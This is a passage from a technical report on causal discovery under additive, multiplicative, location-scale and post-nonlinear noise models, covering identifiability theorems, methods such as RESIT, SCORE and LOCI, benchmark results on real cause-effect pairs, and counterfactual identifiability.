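RESIT's accuracy depends on sample size. Peters and colleagues simulated 15 variables with nonlinear functions, normal noise and about 15 arrows per graph. With 500 samples, RESIT's graphs differed from the true ones by 10.1 arrows on average, compared with 13.9 for the PC algorithm, which uses conditional independences. With 100 samples, the averages were 15.4 for RESIT and 14.2 for PC. A graph with no arrows would differ by about 15, so 100 samples were too few to be useful by this measure.

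They also tested the methods on three variables from German weather stations: altitude, average temperature and hours of sunshine. LiNGAM's linear model made temperature the cause of altitude. RESIT made altitude a cause of both other variables, which is clearly right, but drew an arrow from temperature to sunshine, which they think is probably backwards. The residuals for temperature were still dependent on the other variables (p = 0.012), so the model was at best approximately true.

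### Finding leaves from the log density

Rolland, Cevher and colleagues (2022), in *Score matching enables causal discovery of nonlinear additive noise models*, find leaves without testing any residuals. They assume normal noise and functions that are nonlinear in every parent. The score of variable j, the derivative of the log density with respect to xⱼ, is then

sⱼ = −(xⱼ − fⱼ)/σⱼ² + Σ (∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)(xᵢ − fᵢ)/σᵢ²,

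where the sum runs over the children i of variable j, and each f is a function of its variable's parents. A leaf has no children, so the sum vanishes. Since fⱼ doesn't contain xⱼ, differentiating once more with respect to xⱼ gives −1/σⱼ², which is the same at every point. So the second log-derivative of a leaf is constant.

For the converse, suppose that variable j has children but its second log-derivative is a constant c. Then sⱼ = cxⱼ + g, where g doesn't contain xⱼ. Let k be a child of j that isn't a parent of any other child of j, such as the last one in the causal order. In the formula for sⱼ, xₖ appears only in the term for k, so the derivative of sⱼ with respect to xₖ is (∂fₖ/∂xⱼ)/σₖ². It also equals ∂g/∂xₖ, which doesn't contain xⱼ. So fₖ is linear in xⱼ, which contradicts the assumption that it is nonlinear.

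For example, let X and N be independent standard normal variables, and let Y = X² + N. Up to a constant, the log density is −x²/2 − (y − x²)²/2. Its second derivative in y is −1, a constant, while its second derivative in x is −1 + 2y − 6x², which varies, so the criterion correctly identifies Y as the leaf. In the linear exercise model from the start of this report, the second log-derivatives are −5 for exercise, −10 for calories and −1 for weight loss. All three are constant, so the criterion can't identify the leaf. Choosing the variable whose value is closest to zero would correctly pick weight loss, but only because the three noise variances are equal.

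The SCORE algorithm estimates the second log-derivatives at every data point, removes the variable whose derivatives vary least, and repeats. It computes these estimates using Stein's identity, which relates the score to averages of known functions over the data, so it doesn't need to estimate the density itself. A standard pruning method then deletes unnecessary arrows.

In simulations with 20 variables and about 80 arrows per graph, an average of only 3.1 true arrows ran against SCORE's ordering. The average was 13.6 for CAM, which fits causal additive models by searching for the most likely order, and 18.3 for sorting the variables by variance. Yet SCORE's final graphs still differed from the true ones by 47.5 arrows, compared with 54.2 for CAM. Most of the errors therefore came from deciding which arrows to keep, and the leaf property doesn't help with that. On sparser graphs with 20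 variables, SCORE took about 33 seconds and CAM more than 300. Rolland and colleagues also tested both methods on real protein-signalling data, with 853 observations of 11 variables and 17 accepted arrows. SCORE and CAM each got 12 arrows wrong, only five fewer than a graph with no arrows would.

The constant second derivative is specific to normal noise. The method did about as well in simulations with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, but Rolland and colleagues had no proof for that case. *Score matching through the roof* (Montagna, Faller and colleagues, 2024) gives a criterion that works for other noise distributions and for linear functions too, as long as the model is identifiable. The score of a leaf depends only on its own noise term, and the leaf's residual from a regression on all the other variables equals that noise term. So a variable is a leaf exactly when its residual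 predicts its score without error. The paper also gives conditions under which the score reveals some direct causes even when other variables are hidden.

### Tests on real cause-effect pairs

Simulated data can show that a method works when its assumptions hold. To find out how often real mechanisms come close enough to those assumptions, Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics, and gave reasons for the true causal direction of each. They used the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. Some pairs are nearly duplicates, such as the age of abalone paired with four closely related weights, so they weighted the pairs to make every dataset count equally.

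For each pair, Mooij and colleagues rescaled both variables, fitted a smooth curve in both directions and chose the direction with the higher HSIC p-value. This method was right 63% of the time (±10 points). If each dataset counts as one decision, guessing would score 50% with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so 63% could well be luck. They say they would need more pairs to draw statistically significant conclusions. They also ranked the decisions by confidence and computed the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.74 (±0.05), which is better evidence that the residuals carry information about direction. An entropy-based version was right 69% of the time (±10) with an area of 0.68 (±0.06), and the differences between the two methods weren't significant.

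Accuracy has fallen as this collection has grown. Zhang and Hyvärinen report that the post-nonlinear model got all eight of the original pairs right. Peters and colleagues tested an additive noise method much like the one above on 86 pairs and found an accuracy of 72% (±6), with the most confident fifth of decisions all correct. On the 95 pairs, accuracy was 63%. The weighting also changed, from treating the collection as 68 independent pairs to giving each of the 37 datasets equal weight. I trust the later figure more because the earlier interval was probably too narrow.

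Versions that assume normal distributions did hardly better than chance on the real pairs, although they did very well in simulations with a normal cause and nearly additive normal noise. Mooij and colleagues suspect that real data usually aren't normal, which is a reason to be cautious about SCORE, since it makes the same assumption. Rounding also caused problems because it makes values repeat, and entropy estimates are unreliable when they do. One estimator that ignored repeated values did worse than chance on the real pairs but well on the simulated ones.

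The HSIC versions were more robust. Across the real pairs and four kinds of simulated data, they were right between 63% and 85% of the time, even though the simulations included non-additive noise, measurement error and, in one setting, a hidden common cause.

### Noise level and sample size

The amount of noise affects how much evidence a sample contains about causal direction. In the uniform example, let N range over [−c, c] instead of [−0.5, 0.5]. The evidence comes from the extreme values of Y, where the possible range of X narrows. The fraction of the data in those regions is c if c is at most 1, and 1/c if c is larger. With c = 0.5, half the points fall there. With c = 0.01 or c = 100, only 1% do, or about five points in a sample of 500. Both models fit when there is very little noise, because the points lie almost on a straight line, and also when there is very much, because X and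 Y are nearly independent.

If f is curved, the causal direction can still show when there is little noise. The spread of X around the reverse curve is then roughly the noise divided by the slope of f, so it varies with Y even if the noise is tiny. In Mooij and colleagues' low-noise simulations, the HSIC versions stayed within the range above. Curvature doesn't help when there is a lot of noise, because the noise obscures the curve.

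Testing each direction separately on a finite sample has four possible outcomes. Zhang and Hyvärinen accept a direction only if exactly one test finds no dependence. If neither test finds dependence, the data may come from an exceptional class. They generated 2,000 samples from a class II model and another set from a class V model, and their test correctly accepted both directions each time. But a small sample, a nearly linear function or extreme noise gives the same outcome for a model that is identifiable in theory, and the test result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

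If the tests reject both directions, no model in the class fits. The mechanism may not be additive, a hidden variable may affect both, or the measurements may contain error. Rejecting both becomes more likely as the sample grows, because few real mechanisms are exactly additive and a large enough sample reveals even small departures. Testing each direction separately is therefore most useful when the sample is large enough to rule out the wrong direction but too small to detect the flaws in the right one. Choosing the direction with the less dependent residuals always gives an answer, which let Mooij and colleagues score every pair. But that choice doesn't show whether the chosen model fits well or both models fit badly, so reporting both p-values with it is useful.

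## Multiplicative and location-scale noise

In a multiplicative noise model, the noise grows and shrinks in proportion to the signal. A variable Z follows the model if

Z = f(parents of Z) × N,

where f is never zero and N is independent of the parents. If N has density h, the density of Z given its parents is

p(z | parents) = (1/|f|) h(z/f).

Dividing z by f stretches the noise distribution by a factor of |f|, and the factor 1/|f| keeps the total probability equal to one. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) requires f to be non-zero everywhere so that this density exists. Wherever f was zero, Z would be zero whatever the noise.

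### What scaling allows

Suppose a shop's daily takings equal a typical figure for the season times a luck factor that lies between 0.8 and 1.25 on most days. Most days then bring in 800 to 1,250 in a season with typical takings of 1,000, and 8,000 to 12,500 in a season with typical takings of 10,000. The ratio between any two percentiles stays the same, and so does the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. The Poisson counts discussed earlier don't fit this pattern either. When their mean rises 25-fold, their standard deviation rises fivefold, whereas additive noise would leave it unchanged and multiplicative noise would raise it 25-fold.

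The model also restricts the sign of Z. A continuous f that is never zero keeps one sign, so the sign of Z depends only on the sign of N, and Z has the same chance of being positive for every setting of the parents. The model is therefore a poor choice for a firm's profit, because firms make losses more often when demand is low.

If N has mean zero, the parents change the spread of Z but leave its average at zero. For example, let X be the amount of news about a company and Y = f(X) × N the day's change in its share price. The covariance of X and Y is the average of X f(X) N, which equals the average of X f(X) times the average of N, so it is zero. A regression of Y on X therefore gives a flat line, and an algorithm that tests for correlation would delete the arrow between them. The size of the changes still depends on X, since the average of Y² given X is f(X)² times the variance of N. An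 HSIC test would detect this dependence in a large enough sample.

The usual defence of multiplicative noise adapts the central limit argument for normal noise. If many independent influences each change Z by a small percentage, their effects add up on the log scale, so log N is approximately normal and N is approximately log-normal. This suits quantities that grow by random percentages, such as savings or populations. But the argument explains the distribution of N better than its independence from the parents. If small firms have larger percentage swings than big ones, the noise depends on firm size and the model fails. The argument also can't justify noise with mean zero, because log-normal noise is always positive.

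As in the additive model, f and N are determined only up to a constant, because f × N equals (cf) × (N/c) for any non-zero c. When Z is positive, we can scale N to average one, which makes f the average of Z given its parents. When N averages zero, we can scale it to have variance one and make f positive, so that f is the standard deviation of Z given its parents. The ratio f(x′)/f(x) doesn't depend on the choice of c.

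### Taking logarithms

If f and N are positive, then log Z = log f + log N, which is an additive noise model. For two positive variables, Y = f(X) × N holds exactly when log Y is a function of log X plus independent noise, because any function of X is also a function of log X. The same holds with X and Y swapped. So among multiplicative models, the causal direction is identifiable under Hoyer and colleagues' condition, applied to the logarithms.

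With log-normal noise, the additive result for normal noise says that a reverse model needs log f to be a straight line in log X, and log X to be normal. A straight line in logarithms is a power law, so the exception is

Y = cX^a × N, with X and N log-normal.

For example, let Y = X^0.8 × N, where log X and log N have mean zero and variances 1 and 0.36. Taking logarithms gives the reversible normal model from the last section, so M = X/Y^0.8 = X^0.36 × N^(−0.8) is independent of Y and has the same distribution as N. The reverse model X = Y^0.8 × M therefore fits equally well. This case matters in practice because power laws with roughly log-normal scatter are common, such as those biologists use to relate metabolic rate to body mass.

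Other exceptions have exponential noise. In one, X and N are independent and exponentially distributed with mean one, and Y = N/X. This is the earlier example with log A and log B, before taking logarithms. The reverse model is X = M/(1 + Y), where M = X + N is independent of Y. Another exception has a joint density proportional to exp(−x − y − xy) for positive x and y. It satisfies both Y = N/(1 + X) and X = M/(1 + Y), with exponential noise in both directions. After taking logarithms, it belongs to class III in Zhang and Hyvärinen's list. Exchanging x and y leaves the density unchanged, so no method could find the direction from the data.

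Logarithms can't be used when N can be negative, and exceptions exist in that case too. One example is the density proportional to exp(−(x² + y² + x²y²)/2). Given X, Y is normal with mean zero and variance 1/(1 + X²), and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. So Y = N/√(1 + X²) and X = M/√(1 + Y²) both hold, where N and M are standard normal, N is independent of X, and M is independent of Y.

Little has been written about purely multiplicative noise. Varici and colleagues show in an appendix that interventions on variables with such noise change the score. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, mention it as a special case and test methods on one simulated collection of such data. Most of what is known about it comes from theorems about two wider classes.

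### Two wider classes

A location-scale noise model, also called a heteroscedastic noise model, has the form

Z = f(parents) + g(parents) × N,

where g is positive and N is independent of the parents. With a constant g it is an additive model, and with f = 0 it is a multiplicative one. The parents can now move the distribution and stretch it, but its shape stays fixed. For example, if the 90th percentile is twice as far from the median as the 10th percentile is, this has to hold for every setting of the parents.

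A post-nonlinear model has the form

Z = f₂(f₁(parents) + N),

where f₂ is invertible. Zhang and Hyvärinen think of f₂ as the distortion that a sensor or a measurement adds after the noise has entered. A positive multiplicative model belongs to this class as well, with the exponential function as f₂. In a post-nonlinear model, two settings of the parents that give Z the same median give it the same f₁, and therefore the same distribution. So a multiplicative model whose noise has median zero isn't post-nonlinear, since the median of Z is always zero while its spread changes.

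Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*, prefer location-scale models for this reason. They also argue that location-scale models are easier to fit, because fitting a post-nonlinear model often gets stuck in a poor solution. If an inland town and a coastal town have the same median temperature but the inland town has hotter summers and colder winters, a location-scale model can represent the difference, while a post-nonlinear model can't. The post-nonlinear model is better suited to probabilities, because additive noise in the log-odds makes a probability's distribution lopsided near 0 or 1 and symmetric near 0.5, and a location-scale model can't change the distribution's shape in this way.

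Neither class removes the problem of omitted intermediate variables. Strobl and Lasko note that location-scale models aren't closed under marginalization, so omitting a variable can take a model out of the class. In the earlier example, omitting Y left W = 4X² + 4XN₂ + N₂² + N₃. The shape of the noise in W depends on X, because N₂² skews it to the right when X is zero, while 4XN₂ dominates and makes it nearly normal when X is large.

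### Direction in post-nonlinear models

Every reversible post-nonlinear model belongs to one of Zhang and Hyvärinen's five classes from the last section. But here the conditions on the cause apply after an invertible transformation of it, which makes the exceptions much broader.

Let X be log-normal and Y = log X + N, where N is normal noise. Among additive models, the direction X → Y is identifiable because the noise is normal and the function is curved. But log X and Y are jointly normal, so log X = bY + M for some slope b and noise M independent of Y. Then X = exp(bY + M), which is a post-nonlinear model in the other direction. A researcher who allows for sensor distortion can therefore fail to identify a direction that an additive model would have identified.

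For more than two variables, Zhang and Hyvärinen first use conditional independences to find the Markov equivalence class. They then fit the model to each graph in the class and test whether every noise term is independent of its variable's parents. They prove that the noise terms are jointly independent exactly when these independences hold and each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This avoids searching every graph and testing many variables at once for joint independence.

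### Direction in location-scale models

To see what a reverse location-scale model would require, let L(x, y) be the log of the joint density and let Y = f(X) + g(X)N. The derivative of L with respect to y, multiplied by g(x), depends only on the value n of the noise. If we increase x while holding n fixed, y changes at the rate f′ + g′n, and this product stays constant. Writing G = gf′ + g′(y − f), we get

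∂²L/∂y² + (g/G) ∂²L/∂x∂y + (g′/G) ∂L/∂y = 0

wherever G isn't zero. Now suppose that Y is really the cause, so that L = log p(y) + log p(x | y). At any fixed x₀ the equation becomes a differential equation for log p(y). The mechanism p(x | y), the values of f, g and their slopes at x₀, and the slope of log p(y) at one point then determine the whole distribution of the cause. With constant g, this is Janzing and Steudel's argument for additive noise.

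Strobl and Lasko derived this result in 2022, as did Immer and colleagues, who worked independently and corrected a sign in Strobl and Lasko's version. Both papers conclude that location-scale models are identifiable apart from special cases, because an equation of this kind must give the same answer at every x₀. Strobl and Lasko extend the result to whole graphs by imposing the two-variable condition on conditional distributions, as Peters and colleagues did for additive noise. Nobody has a complete list of the special cases, so they are less precisely characterized than those for post-nonlinear models.

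For normal noise the list is complete. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, proved that the direction is identifiable if f is nonlinear and invertible. Immer and colleagues restate the more detailed theorem behind this, with a correction. If both directions have normal noise, there are only two possibilities:

- The model is linear with constant spread, and both variables are normal.
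- f = P/Q and g = 1/√Q, where Q is a positive quadratic and P is a polynomial of degree two or less. The reverse model has the same form.

The example with variance 1/(1 + X²) is of the second kind, with P = 0 and Q = 1 + x². In this kind, the spread has to shrink to zero as X becomes very large or very negative, which few mechanisms would do in practice. The result also settles many purely multiplicative cases where the simpler theorem doesn't apply because a constant f isn't invertible. For example, Y = e^X × N with normal N has no reverse location-scale model with normal noise, because its spread grows with X.

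Sun and Schulte (2023) consider other noise distributions in *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models*. They find that when the noise is exponential in both directions, a reverse model exists only if 1/g and 1/k, where k is the reverse scale, are both constant or both linear with the same coefficient. The density exp(−x − y − xy) is an example of the linear case.

They also wrongly state that g and k must be constant when the noise is uniform in both directions. Let X and Y be uniformly distributed over the triangle 0 < y < x < 1. Given X, Y is uniform between 0 and X, so Y = X × N. Given Y, X is uniform between Y and 1, so X = Y + (1 − Y) × M. N and M are both uniform on [0, 1], and neither scale is constant. The proof sets the derivative of the cause's density to zero, which is valid only if the cause is uniform.

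The differential equation needs densities that are smooth over the whole line, so it doesn't apply to variables with a limited range, such as those in the triangle. *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct criterion for these variables. For each value of Y, it rescales X by subtracting the lowest possible value of X and dividing by the width of its range. If the rescaled X still depends on Y, no reverse model exists. In the triangle, the rescaled variable is (X − Y)/(1 − Y), which is uniform for every Y, so the direction isn't identifiable. The paper concludes that identifiability generally requires milder conditions for bounded variables than for unbounded ones.

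### Fitting an additive model when the spread changes

An additive method can be confidently wrong about data with multiplicative noise. Let X be the logarithm of a machine's expected lifetime and let Y = e^X × N be its actual lifetime, where N is exponential with mean one. Suppose that the failure rate A = e^(−X) varies between machines and is also exponential with mean one. Then Y = N/A, and

X = log(1 + Y) + M, where M = −log(A + N) is independent of Y.

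So an additive model fits perfectly from lifetime to durability, the wrong direction. No additive model fits in the true direction, because the spread of lifetime grows with durability. With an additive method, more data would only strengthen the apparent evidence that lifetime causes durability.

Choosing a wider model class is not automatically safer. A location-scale method can't solve this problem, because its class includes both the true multiplicative model and the additive reverse model. Only the narrower multiplicative class gives the right answer. It rules out the reverse direction because the sign of X couldn't depend on Y in a reverse multiplicative model, but here machines that last longer are more likely to have a positive X.

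Immer and colleagues tested two additive-noise methods, RESIT and CAM, on simulated pairs of variables. CAM used normal likelihoods with constant variance. Their method, LOCI, fits both f and g with a neural network, then compares the two directions by likelihood or by how strongly the residuals depend on the assumed cause. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each method found the right direction.

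| Simulated noise | RESIT | CAM | LOCI, likelihood | LOCI, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Location-scale | 61 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Location-scale, sigmoid functions | 6 | 53 | 100 | 89 |
| Multiplicative | 2 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

RESIT's 2% accuracy on multiplicative noise is far worse than guessing, so the changing spread must have biased it towards the wrong direction. CAM does better, but its margin between the two directions can be tiny. On one multiplicative pair, the additive likelihoods favoured the wrong direction by about 0.001, while the location-scale likelihoods favoured the right one by about 0.155.

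The SCORE algorithm can also miss a true leaf with normal location-scale noise, because the leaf's second log-derivative is −1/g², which varies with its parents instead of staying constant.

On real data the advantage of location-scale models is less clear. Immer and colleagues also tested LOCI on the real cause-effect pairs that Mooij and colleagues collected. With a neural network, it was right 57% of the time using likelihoods and 60% using independence, compared with 57% for RESIT and 58% for CAM. Strobl and Lasko's location-scale method reached 82%. Since LOCI and that method assume the same class of mechanisms, the difference must come from how they estimate f and g and how they compare directions.

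### Getting the noise distribution wrong

Comparing likelihoods requires a formula for the noise density, and researchers usually choose the normal density. Sun and Schulte tested what happens when this choice is wrong. They simulated Y = f(X) + αg(X)N with 10,000 points per dataset, varying α to change the amount of noise. They applied LOCI and CAREFL, the likelihood method of Khemakhem and colleagues, assuming normal noise in both.

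When the true noise was normal, CAREFL and LOCI both got all ten datasets right at every noise level. When it was uniform, both got 70% right at α = 1 and 10% at α = 5 and 10. Independence tests on the residuals of the same fitted models gave the right answer 100% of the time at those three noise levels. At α = 0.1, they were right 90% of the time for CAREFL and 70% for LOCI.

According to Sun and Schulte, the failures occur when the model assumes the wrong noise distribution and, after both variables are standardized, the effect varies more given the cause than the cause does given the effect. Higher conditional variance lowers the fitted likelihood, which favors the wrong direction. With the correct noise distribution, the true direction still has the higher likelihood. About 40% of the real pairs in Mooij and colleagues' collection have this misleading pattern of variances.

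Uniform noise has an entropy about 0.18 nats lower than normal noise with the same standard deviation. A normal likelihood ignores that difference, so even with perfect estimates of f and g, the true direction loses an average of 0.18 nats of log-likelihood per observation. The wrong direction loses an amount that depends on how far X, given Y, is from normal. If both methods' models of the supposed cause are accurate and this second loss is smaller than 0.18, the wrong direction scores higher, and a larger sample makes this mistake more likely. Sun and Schulte did find that accuracy often fell as the sample grew.

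They then ran 336 settings with uniform, exponential and other non-normal noise. CAREFL's likelihood comparison was right less than half the time in 289 of them and never right in 110. An independence test using the same fitted functions was more accurate in 333 settings and was right less than half the time in only six.

The test is robust because it needs only the conditional mean and standard deviation of Y. The mean is f + g × E[N], and the standard deviation is g times that of N. Subtracting the mean from Y and dividing by the standard deviation gives

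(N − E[N]) / sd(N),

from which X has disappeared. The result is independent of X whatever the distribution of N, as long as N has a finite variance and the two estimates are accurate. A normal likelihood can still supply the estimates, because its optimum at each x is the true mean and standard deviation, even if the noise isn't normal.

Independence tests need more data than likelihood comparisons. With 500 points and the correct noise distribution, CAREFL's likelihood comparison was more accurate than the independence test in 49 of 84 settings. With 5,000 points, the two were almost always about equally accurate. On 99 real pairs, the independence version of CAREFL was right 82% of the time and the likelihood version 73%. Sun and Schulte credit the success of location-scale methods on these pairs to their weaker assumption, but LOCI makes the same assumption and scored no more than 60%.

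### Avoiding the choice of distribution

Recent methods either allow more noise distributions or avoid specifying one. *Flow-Based Non-stationary Temporal Regime Causal Structure Learning* (Rahmani and Frossard, 2025) uses a neural network to learn the noise density from the data. The method handles time series whose causal graph changes between periods, such as recordings before and during an epileptic seizure. Rahmani and Frossard prove that location-scale models for such series are identifiable under mild assumptions.

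*Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* (Klippert and Marx, 2026) deals with skewed noise, which occurs in data on rainfall and coastal flooding. The method uses the skew-normal density 2φ(n)Φ(λn), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, and λ controls the skew. Setting λ = 0 gives the normal distribution. This family can't represent a skewness above about 1, while exponential noise has a skewness of 2. Klippert and Marx report that the method still works beyond this range, was the most reliable one on highly skewed data, and matched the best alternatives elsewhere.

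*Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) uses no formula for the noise. In a location-scale model, each percentile of Y given X equals f(X) plus g(X) times the same percentile of N. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of Y is therefore g(X) times a constant. The method divides the residuals by this gap. The constant is unknown, but it only rescales the residuals, so it doesn't affect whether they depend on X. The method estimates the percentiles with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many prediction tasks with tabular data, without retraining it. It then removes leaves one at a time, as RESIT does. It averaged 90% accuracy across 19 collections of cause-effect pairs.

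Xia and colleagues subtract an estimate of f and take the log of the absolute residual, which for a leaf is log g + log|N|. This model is additive, so the parents shift every percentile of the log residual by the same amount. Their algorithm regresses several percentiles on the other variables and treats a variable as a leaf if the coefficients agree across percentiles. This comparison replaces independence tests, which work poorly with many variables. A good estimate of f is important because the logarithm magnifies errors in residuals close to zero.

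## Recovering the noise: counterfactuals and likelihoods

In additive and multiplicative models, we can solve for the noise if we know a variable's value, its parents and the function f. The residual methods above rely on this. The noise is N = Z − f in an additive model, Z/f in a multiplicative model, (Z − f)/g in a location-scale model and f₂⁻¹(Z) − f₁ in a post-nonlinear model. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) calls a mechanism bijective if, for each setting of the parents, every value of the variable comes from exactly one value of the noise.

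Many mechanisms aren't bijective. In the earlier model where exercise and calorie burning each take two values, an exerciser burns many calories whenever N exceeds 0.1, so seeing an exerciser burn many calories tells us only that N lies between 0.1 and 1. If two noise terms enter one equation, as in W = (2X + N₂)² + N₃, the values of W and X can't determine both noise terms.

### Abduction, action and prediction

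A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Judea Pearl's method for computing it has three steps. We infer the noise from what we observed (abduction), replace the equation of the variable we want to change (action), and run the equations again with the inferred noise (prediction).

Suppose that X causes Y, that f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 20, and that we observe x = 1 and y = 12. What would Y have been if X had been 2?

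| Step | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | N = 12 − 10 = 2 | N = 12/10 = 1.2 |
| Action | set X = 2 | set X = 2 |
| Prediction | Y = 20 + 2 = 22 | Y = 20 × 1.2 = 24 |

An intervention on new cases skips the first step, because each new case has its own noise. In the exercise model, someone with exercise 1, calories 3 and weight loss 10 has all three noise terms equal to 1. If this person had burned 5, exercise would still have been 1 and weight loss would have been 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. Setting everybody's calories to 5 gave a lower average of 15 earlier, because the noise averages zero across people. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains why counterfactuals need stronger assumptions than interventions. Inferring the noise requires knowing how it combines with the other variables, and the distribution of the data doesn't fully determine that.

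A large sample would show which model in the table is right, because the spread of Y is the same at x = 1 and x = 2 in the additive model and twice as large at x = 2 in the multiplicative one. But two models can imply exactly the same distributions and still give different answers for individual cases.

### Same distributions, different counterfactuals

Let X be 1 or −1, and let N be standard normal and independent of X. Suppose the additive model is Y = N, where f is zero, and the multiplicative model is Y = XN. Since −N has the same distribution as N, Y is standard normal in both models for either value of X, whether we observe that value or set it, so no experiment on X can distinguish them. Yet if we observe x = 1 and y = 0.7, the additive model implies that Y would still have been 0.7 had X been −1, while the multiplicative model implies −0.7. Changing X reverses the sign of every individual's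 outcome in the multiplicative model but has no effect in the additive one. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives a version in which the noise is also 1 or −1, and notes that the two models have different graphs even though they agree under every intervention.

The example also shows a risk in treating f as a standard deviation, which is always positive. If f keeps one sign, we can multiply both f and N by −1 without changing anything. Here f(x) = x changes sign, so replacing it with |f| turns Y = XN into Y = N, which changes the counterfactuals even though every distribution stays the same.

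De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, constructs a similar example from a fictitious medical trial. The trial assigns each patient a random dose T between 0 and 10, and the health outcome is normal with variance 1 and mean m(T) = 10 sin(πT/14). Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, which is 2.82 below the average of 7.82 for that dose. The average at a dose of 6 is 9.75. Three models give the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, but different answers about what Alice would have scored at 6:

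- In Y = m(T) + U, she stays 2.82 below average and scores 6.93.
- In Y = m(T) + sign(5 − T)U, the noise changes sign at a dose of 5, so she ends up 2.82 above average and scores 12.57.
- If each patient has a separate normal noise value for every dose, with a correlation of 0.61 between doses 4 and 6, her score is uncertain, with mean 8.04 and standard deviation 0.80.

In the additive model, each patient's outcome would be at the same percentile at every dose. De Lara notes that changing the coefficients of m or the distribution of U changes the outcomes, but patients still keep their percentiles across doses. Researchers who choose additive noise because it is easy to fit therefore also make an assumption about individuals.

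### Monotone mechanisms

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state conditions under which observational data do determine the counterfactuals. Suppose that we know the parents X of a variable Y, and that Y and its noise are single numbers. There are two conditions:

- The noise is independent of the parents.
- Y strictly increases with the noise for every setting of the parents, or strictly decreases with it for every setting.

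The proof uses percentiles. Let F(y | x) be the probability that Y is at most y given X = x. If Y increases with the noise, an observed y has the same percentile among outcomes at x as its noise value has among all noise values. The noise is independent of the parents, so its percentile means the same thing at x′ as at x. The counterfactual outcome is therefore the value at that percentile among outcomes at x′:

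y′ = F⁻¹(F(y | x) | x′)

If Y decreases with the noise, the noise has the mirrored percentile, but the formula doesn't change. The formula doesn't depend on the noise distribution or on how the noise enters the equation. In the table above, suppose the additive noise is normal with standard deviation 2 and the multiplicative noise is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Both models then put 12 at the 84th percentile when x = 1. At x = 2, the 84th percentile is 22 in the additive model and 24 in the multiplicative model, so data from both settings of X determine the counterfactual value of Y.

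Additive models, post-nonlinear models and location-scale models with a positive g all meet the second condition. The model Y = XN doesn't, because Y increases with N when X is 1 but decreases when X is −1. De Lara's second model fails at a dose of 5 for the same reason.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when an invertible function that doesn't depend on the parents converts one noise into the other. This is why moving a constant from f to N doesn't change the counterfactuals. Converting the noise in Y = N into the noise in Y = XN requires dividing by x, which is the value of a parent, so these two mechanisms give different counterfactuals.

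These conditions matter for neural networks trained to generate each variable from its parents. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, warn that such a network is trained only to match the observed distribution. In their example, T is a coin toss and the noise U is uniform on [0, 1]. When T = 1, Y = U. When T = 0, Y could be U − 1 or −U, and a network could learn either because they have the same distribution. If we observe T = 0 and Y = −0.2, the first function implies that Y would have been 0.8 had T been 1, and the second implies 0.2.

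The theorem doesn't extend to noise with several dimensions. If the noise is a pair of independent standard normal variables, we can rotate the pair by an angle that depends on x without changing its distribution, so the same data are consistent with many counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove a general impossibility result of this kind.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues saw the problem in an experiment where two hidden numbers determine an ellipse and an observed angle picks a point on it. A network has to predict the other points on the same ellipse. Its average error was 607% when the angle was independent of the hidden numbers, but 1% when a recorded third variable influenced both and the network used that variable. The third variable changes the distribution of the hidden numbers, and requiring a single mechanism to fit all the resulting distributions rules out the rotations.

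They also tested the one-dimensional theorem on simulated video streaming. The outcome is the download speed, the cause is the video quality that the player requests, and the noise is the capacity of the slowest network link. More capacity means a higher speed at any quality, which gives a physical reason to assume a monotone mechanism. When the player chose the quality at random, the counterfactual predictions had 4.1% of the mean squared error of a standard simulator, built on the assumption that video quality doesn't affect speed. When network conditions influenced the choice, the independence condition failed. They still reduced the error to 10% of the standard simulator's by using an instrumental variable, which affects speed only through the choice of quality.

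### Likelihoods and sampling

Being able to solve for the noise also gives an explicit formula for the density of the data. If n(z) is the vector of noise terms that produces the variables z, then

p(z) = p_N(n(z)) × |det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the variables. The determinant accounts for how much the conversion stretches or compresses volume. In the exercise model, N₁ = X, N₂ = Y − 2X and N₃ = W − 3Y, so J is:

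| | X | Y | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| N₂ | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| N₃ | 0 | −3 | 1 |

If we list the variables in causal order, a noise term never depends on later variables, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. For additive noise these are all 1, whatever the functions, and

log p(z) = Σ log pᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ).

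For location-scale noise the diagonal entries are 1/gᵢ, so

log p(z) = Σ [log pᵢ((zᵢ − fᵢ)/gᵢ) − log gᵢ].

The map in the other direction, from noise to variables, has Jacobian determinant 1 for additive noise and the product of the scales gᵢ for location-scale noise. The density is divided by this product, which gives the −log gᵢ terms in the log-likelihood. Without them, a model with normal noise could raise its likelihood by making g very large, which would shrink every rescaled residual towards zero. If fᵢ is zero and gᵢ is the absolute value of the multiplicative function, each variable's term in the log-likelihood is the log of the multiplicative density from the last section.

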